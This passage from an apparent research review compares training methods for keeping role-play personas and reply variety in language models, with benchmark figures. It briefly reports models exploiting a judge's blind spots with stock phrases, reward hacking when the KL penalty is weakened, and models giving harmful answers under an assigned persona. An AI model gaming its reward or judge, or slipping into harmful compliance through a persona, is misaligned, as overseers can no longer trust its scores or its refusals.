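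On CharacterBench, a role-play benchmark, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 3.73 to 3.83, while ordinary SFT lowered it to 3.59. A small Llama model's average rose from 3.68 to 3.80, compared with 3.71 after SFT. Qwen improved most at remembering the conversation so far (3.94 to 4.44), but its score for human-likeness fell slightly, from 3.12 to 3.03. The training seems to have taught the model to keep its facts about the character consistent more than to sound like the character.

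The training examples also came from CharacterBench, and the aspects the model learned to name correspond to the qualities that the benchmark measures. On SocialBench, which supplied no training data, Qwen's average rose from 0.727 to 0.769. Human evaluators talked to each character for only four turns.

Both results count against the idea that all further training strengthens the assistant persona. But the experiments added only a few hundred or a few thousand examples after chat training was finished, while Olmo 3 Think's SFT used millions. Nobody has yet shown what happens when a developer trains a model as intensively toward many characters as companies now train toward one.

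### When a reward for character produces stock phrases

In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained role-playing models on 30,000 examples. A judge model graded each reply, and the reasoning before it, against a rubric that included consistency with the character. Even as the rewards improved, the models kept producing gestures, thoughts and lines that would fit almost any character.

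The researchers blame the way GRPO, the standard method, gives every token in a reply the same credit. If a good reply contains a stock phrase, training reinforces that phrase along with the lines that fit the character.

Role-aware policy optimization (RAPO) adjusts the credit token by token. It calculates the model's uncertainty about the next token twice, with and without the character's description in the prompt:

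s = entropy without the description − entropy with the description

If s is close to zero, the description made little difference at that token, and the token's credit stays the same. Otherwise, RAPO raises the token's credit by up to 20% when the reply scored above average, and reduces its blame by up to 10% when the reply scored below average. Suppose the description of Lestat lowers the entropy at one word from 2.0 to 1.5. That word then gets a weight of 1.2 in an above-average reply and 0.9 in a below-average one.

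The comparison between RAPO and GRPO used the same data, reward and reasoning format for both. The table lists scores out of 100 on CoSER, a role-play benchmark, before training, after GRPO and after RAPO, in that order.

| Model | Average score | Fidelity to the character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42.1, 45.4, 47.9 | 35.7, 34.6, 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.3, 45.8, 47.7 | 37.4, 34.5, 37.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7, 43.3, 44.6 | 30.2, 35.1, 34.0 |

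In both Qwen models, GRPO raised the average score but lowered fidelity, even though the reward was explicitly about role-play. RAPO avoided the drop, but it only left fidelity at its starting level in Qwen2.5 and did slightly worse than GRPO in Llama. Some of GRPO's drop may come from the reasoning step, which the untrained models in the table didn't use. The same kind of reasoning lowered an untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's CharacterBench score from 3.77 to 3.68.

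I read this as a warning that training toward characters can move a model from the assistant's voice to a generic role-play voice, which is no more useful to someone who asked for Lestat. Role-play training by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues had a similar effect, since a thousand personas resembled fewer real people afterward.

The training curves also support this. The model's entropy fell steadily toward zero under GRPO but stayed up under RAPO. When Xu and colleagues restored the full penalty for failed replies, entropy fell again, so penalizing failed attempts at a character seems to be part of how a model learns to give safe replies.

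### Separating variety from the reference model

The remaining methods change the objective itself, and their designers were mostly thinking about variety rather than characters. Soft preference learning, from Slocum and colleagues, gives the two parts of the KL penalty, variety and closeness to the reference model, separate weights:

objective = average reward + α × entropy of π + β × average of log π_ref(y)

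With α equal to β, this is ordinary KL-penalized training. The best model is now:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

This is the ordinary optimum with every probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. If α is twice β, the power is a half, and odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1. A larger α therefore flattens the whole distribution.

The flattening causes a problem for personas, which the earlier Lestat example can illustrate. In that example, the reference model is in character 95% of the time and β is 0.1. For this illustration, we treat "in character" and "assistant-style" as one reply each.

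| α | Reward favours the assistant by 0.5 | No reward gap | Reward favours the character by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 11% in character | 95% | 99.96% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 81% | 98% |
| 1 | 45% | 57% | 69% |

Soft preference learning partly restores Lestat when the reward disfavours him, but weakens him in all other cases. It pushes replies toward an even mixture of Lestat and the assistant, even though the user asked for Lestat. Raising the ordinary penalty to β = 1 would keep him in 92% of replies even under the unfavourable reward, because it preserves the reference model's response to the instruction. Soft preference learning is therefore a better remedy for default collapse than for lost steerability.

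Slocum and colleagues tested the method on chat, maths and calibration. A Mistral 7B chat model trained with it wrote 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. At a given quality, its replies varied more than those of a DPO model sampled at a higher temperature. On hard school maths problems with 128 attempts, the method beat standard DPO by 10%. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely answer is usually right.

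### Raising the reward for rare good answers

When good replies earn equal rewards, those the reference model seldom writes stay rare after KL-penalized training. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

From the formula for the optimum, replies A and B end up equally likely when:

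reward of B − reward of A = β × log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))

MARA picks as its anchor a good reply that is likely under the reference model, then raises the reward of less likely good replies until the target distribution gives them the same probability as the anchor. Suppose two correct maths solutions both receive a reward of 1, one written in a textbook voice and the other in Lestat's, and the reference model is a hundred times as likely to produce the textbook one. At β = 0.1, adding 0.1 × log(100), or about 0.46, to the reward for Lestat's solution makes the two equally likely under the target. When the reference model produces no good replies, the target stays close to the reference model.

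GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without checkable answers, and on a model that designs molecules. They report that it increased variety without reducing quality.

Whether MARA would help a persona depends on what the reward counts as good. If the grader marks Lestat's theatrical answer down, it never qualifies for the bonus. MARA also evens out the probabilities of individual replies, not of voices, so if there are fifty good assistant-style replies for every good one from Lestat, he would still appear only about 2% of the time. When the prompt does assign Lestat, a reward that ignores the persona instruction would also give the bonus to rare assistant-style answers. If the reward checks that instruction, MARA might keep several different ways of playing him, a variety that Xu and colleagues' models seemed to lose under GRPO.

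### Setting how often each view appears

Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the mixture directly. Their method, stance-distribution matching, starts with a target q, such as blunt advice in 30% of replies and gentle advice in 70%. It compares q with p, the mixture that the model actually produces, and adds a second penalty with its own weight, λ:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref) − λ × KL(p, q)

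They prove that the best model keeps ordinary training's distribution of replies within each view and changes only how often each view appears:

new share ∝ (share under ordinary training)^(β/(β+λ)) × (target share)^(λ/(β+λ))

If ordinary training would leave blunt advice at 2%, setting λ equal to β raises it to about 9%, and setting λ to nine times β raises it to 24%. With λ fixed, weakening the KL penalty can no longer drive a view to zero, though the view can still become very rare if the reward gap is large compared with λ.

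A judge model first checks whether a prompt touches the chosen disagreement, then rates each sampled reply on a seven-point scale between the two sides. The training program tallies roughly the last 256 ratings and rewards replies that bring the tally closer to the target.

Training on pooled ratings takes fewer resources but gives a weaker guarantee. A model could take one side on every question about work and the other on every question about family, and still match the target overall. Dierking and colleagues arguably want this, since users care more about the mixture across many requests than about repeated answers to one. But it is less reassuring for steerability, because a model could match the target perfectly and still refuse to switch sides when asked.

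They tried the method in two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each run, a reward model favoured one side of one cultural dimension, while the target applied to a different dimension. The model's default moved to the rewarded side on the first dimension and closer to the target on the second. They call the evaluation preliminary and say that the method doesn't guarantee steerability, which the theory doesn't cover.

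### What the extra variety costs

Asking for replies that the reward model scores lower always reduces the average reward. In the advice example, if gentle replies score 0.5 higher than blunt ones on average, raising the share of blunt advice from 2% to 30% lowers the average reward by 0.14. Slocum and colleagues also saw quality decline as α grew, and got their best results between α = β and α = 1.

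The simpler alternative is to weaken or drop the KL penalty in the hope that the model explores more. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, warns that this can widen the range of solutions but often destabilizes training, which leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on the first attempt. The Olmo 3 team did not have these problems, so the risk probably depends on the rest of the training setup.

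Judge models are a weaker part of this evidence. In PersonaArena, the combined judges' scores had a correlation of 0.683 with human ratings, but the correlation for one judge alone, DeepSeek-R1, was only 0.330. Training on a judge's scores is riskier than reporting them, because the model can learn what the judge overrates over thousands of attempts. Xu and colleagues' stock phrases are an example. In their human evaluation, though, people preferred RAPO to the untrained models 70% of the time and to the other reinforcement learning methods 55–60% of the time. Dierking and colleagues used the same judge to steer their stance mixture and to measure it.

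*Character-R1* uses no judge during training, but its word-overlap reward can give a low score to a reply that is perfectly in character if it shares few words with the reference.

### The case for a firm default

Most people never assign a persona, and they are better served by a model that behaves consistently. Someone who asks about a drug interaction, for example, should get a careful answer every time, even if the developer wants variety. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing is the purpose of post-training, since it makes good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare. They also acknowledge that a narrow default is a useful fallback when the model has no information about the user.

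Flattening can undo this. If ordinary training gets a model to refuse a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000, soft preference learning with α at twice β would turn those odds of 999 to 1 into about 32 to 1. The model would then comply about 3% of the time instead of 0.1%. This figure is only a rough guide, because a real model has many ways of refusing and complying, but a thirtyfold increase in the worst behaviour would be a serious drawback of using the method to get livelier stories.

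Safety is also an argument against making models easy to steer into other personas. The models in *The Assistant Axis* were far more likely to give harmful answers when given a suitable persona. The pull toward the default assistant can ruin a long conversation with a model playing Lestat, but it can also bring a model back to refusing harmful requests. Shi and colleagues treat it as an open question whether models should be able to play harmful characters convincingly at all.

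A model can have a narrow default persona and still play other characters when asked. Dierking and colleagues achieved this with two methods, DPO with a strong penalty and recognition training. It is harder to train a model that will play a harmless vampire but keep to its default when the vampire would explain how to hurt people. Flattening every probability doesn't distinguish between these cases. Stance-distribution matching is better suited to this because the developer decides which topics get a target and can leave out safety questions.

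### Which causes the methods address

The altered objectives all act on optimization. Soft preference learning reduces how strongly training amplifies a reward gap, MARA corrects the bias that remains when rewards are equal, and stance-distribution matching limits the gap's effect. MARA also partly compensates for uniform data, since the bias it corrects may come from SFT. But it can only reward a voice that the model still sometimes produces, so it can't restore one that SFT has removed.

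PersonaArena changes the data and which responses are preferred, while *Character-R1* and RAPO change the reward. The gains from all three fit the prediction that stronger training helps a character when the reward favours it. Oh and colleagues' persona-mixed RLVR helped without rewarding character, so putting personas into the prompts may be enough to produce some of the benefit.

None of these methods targets the length of conversations, and none of the studies tracks a persona turn by turn. PersonaArena comes closest to testing length, in a check on the rule that normally ends a scene once the character has revealed enough about themselves. When Shi and colleagues let scenes continue past that point, the simulations took roughly 1.5 to 2.3 times as long to run and the scores of four models rose slightly, by 0.05 to 0.12 points, so the longer scenes evidently didn't weaken these personas.

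That is weaker evidence of persistence than it sounds, because a longer scene gives a character more chances to show a trait and the judges score the scene as a whole. The software also supplies the character's profile, current state and relevant memories at each step, so the instruction is never a hundred rounds of chat back, as Lestat's was. The four models also hadn't had the role-play training.

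The best evidence that a training method can make a persona last longer is still Abdulhai and colleagues' simulated patient, which faded more slowly after reinforcement learning over whole dialogues.
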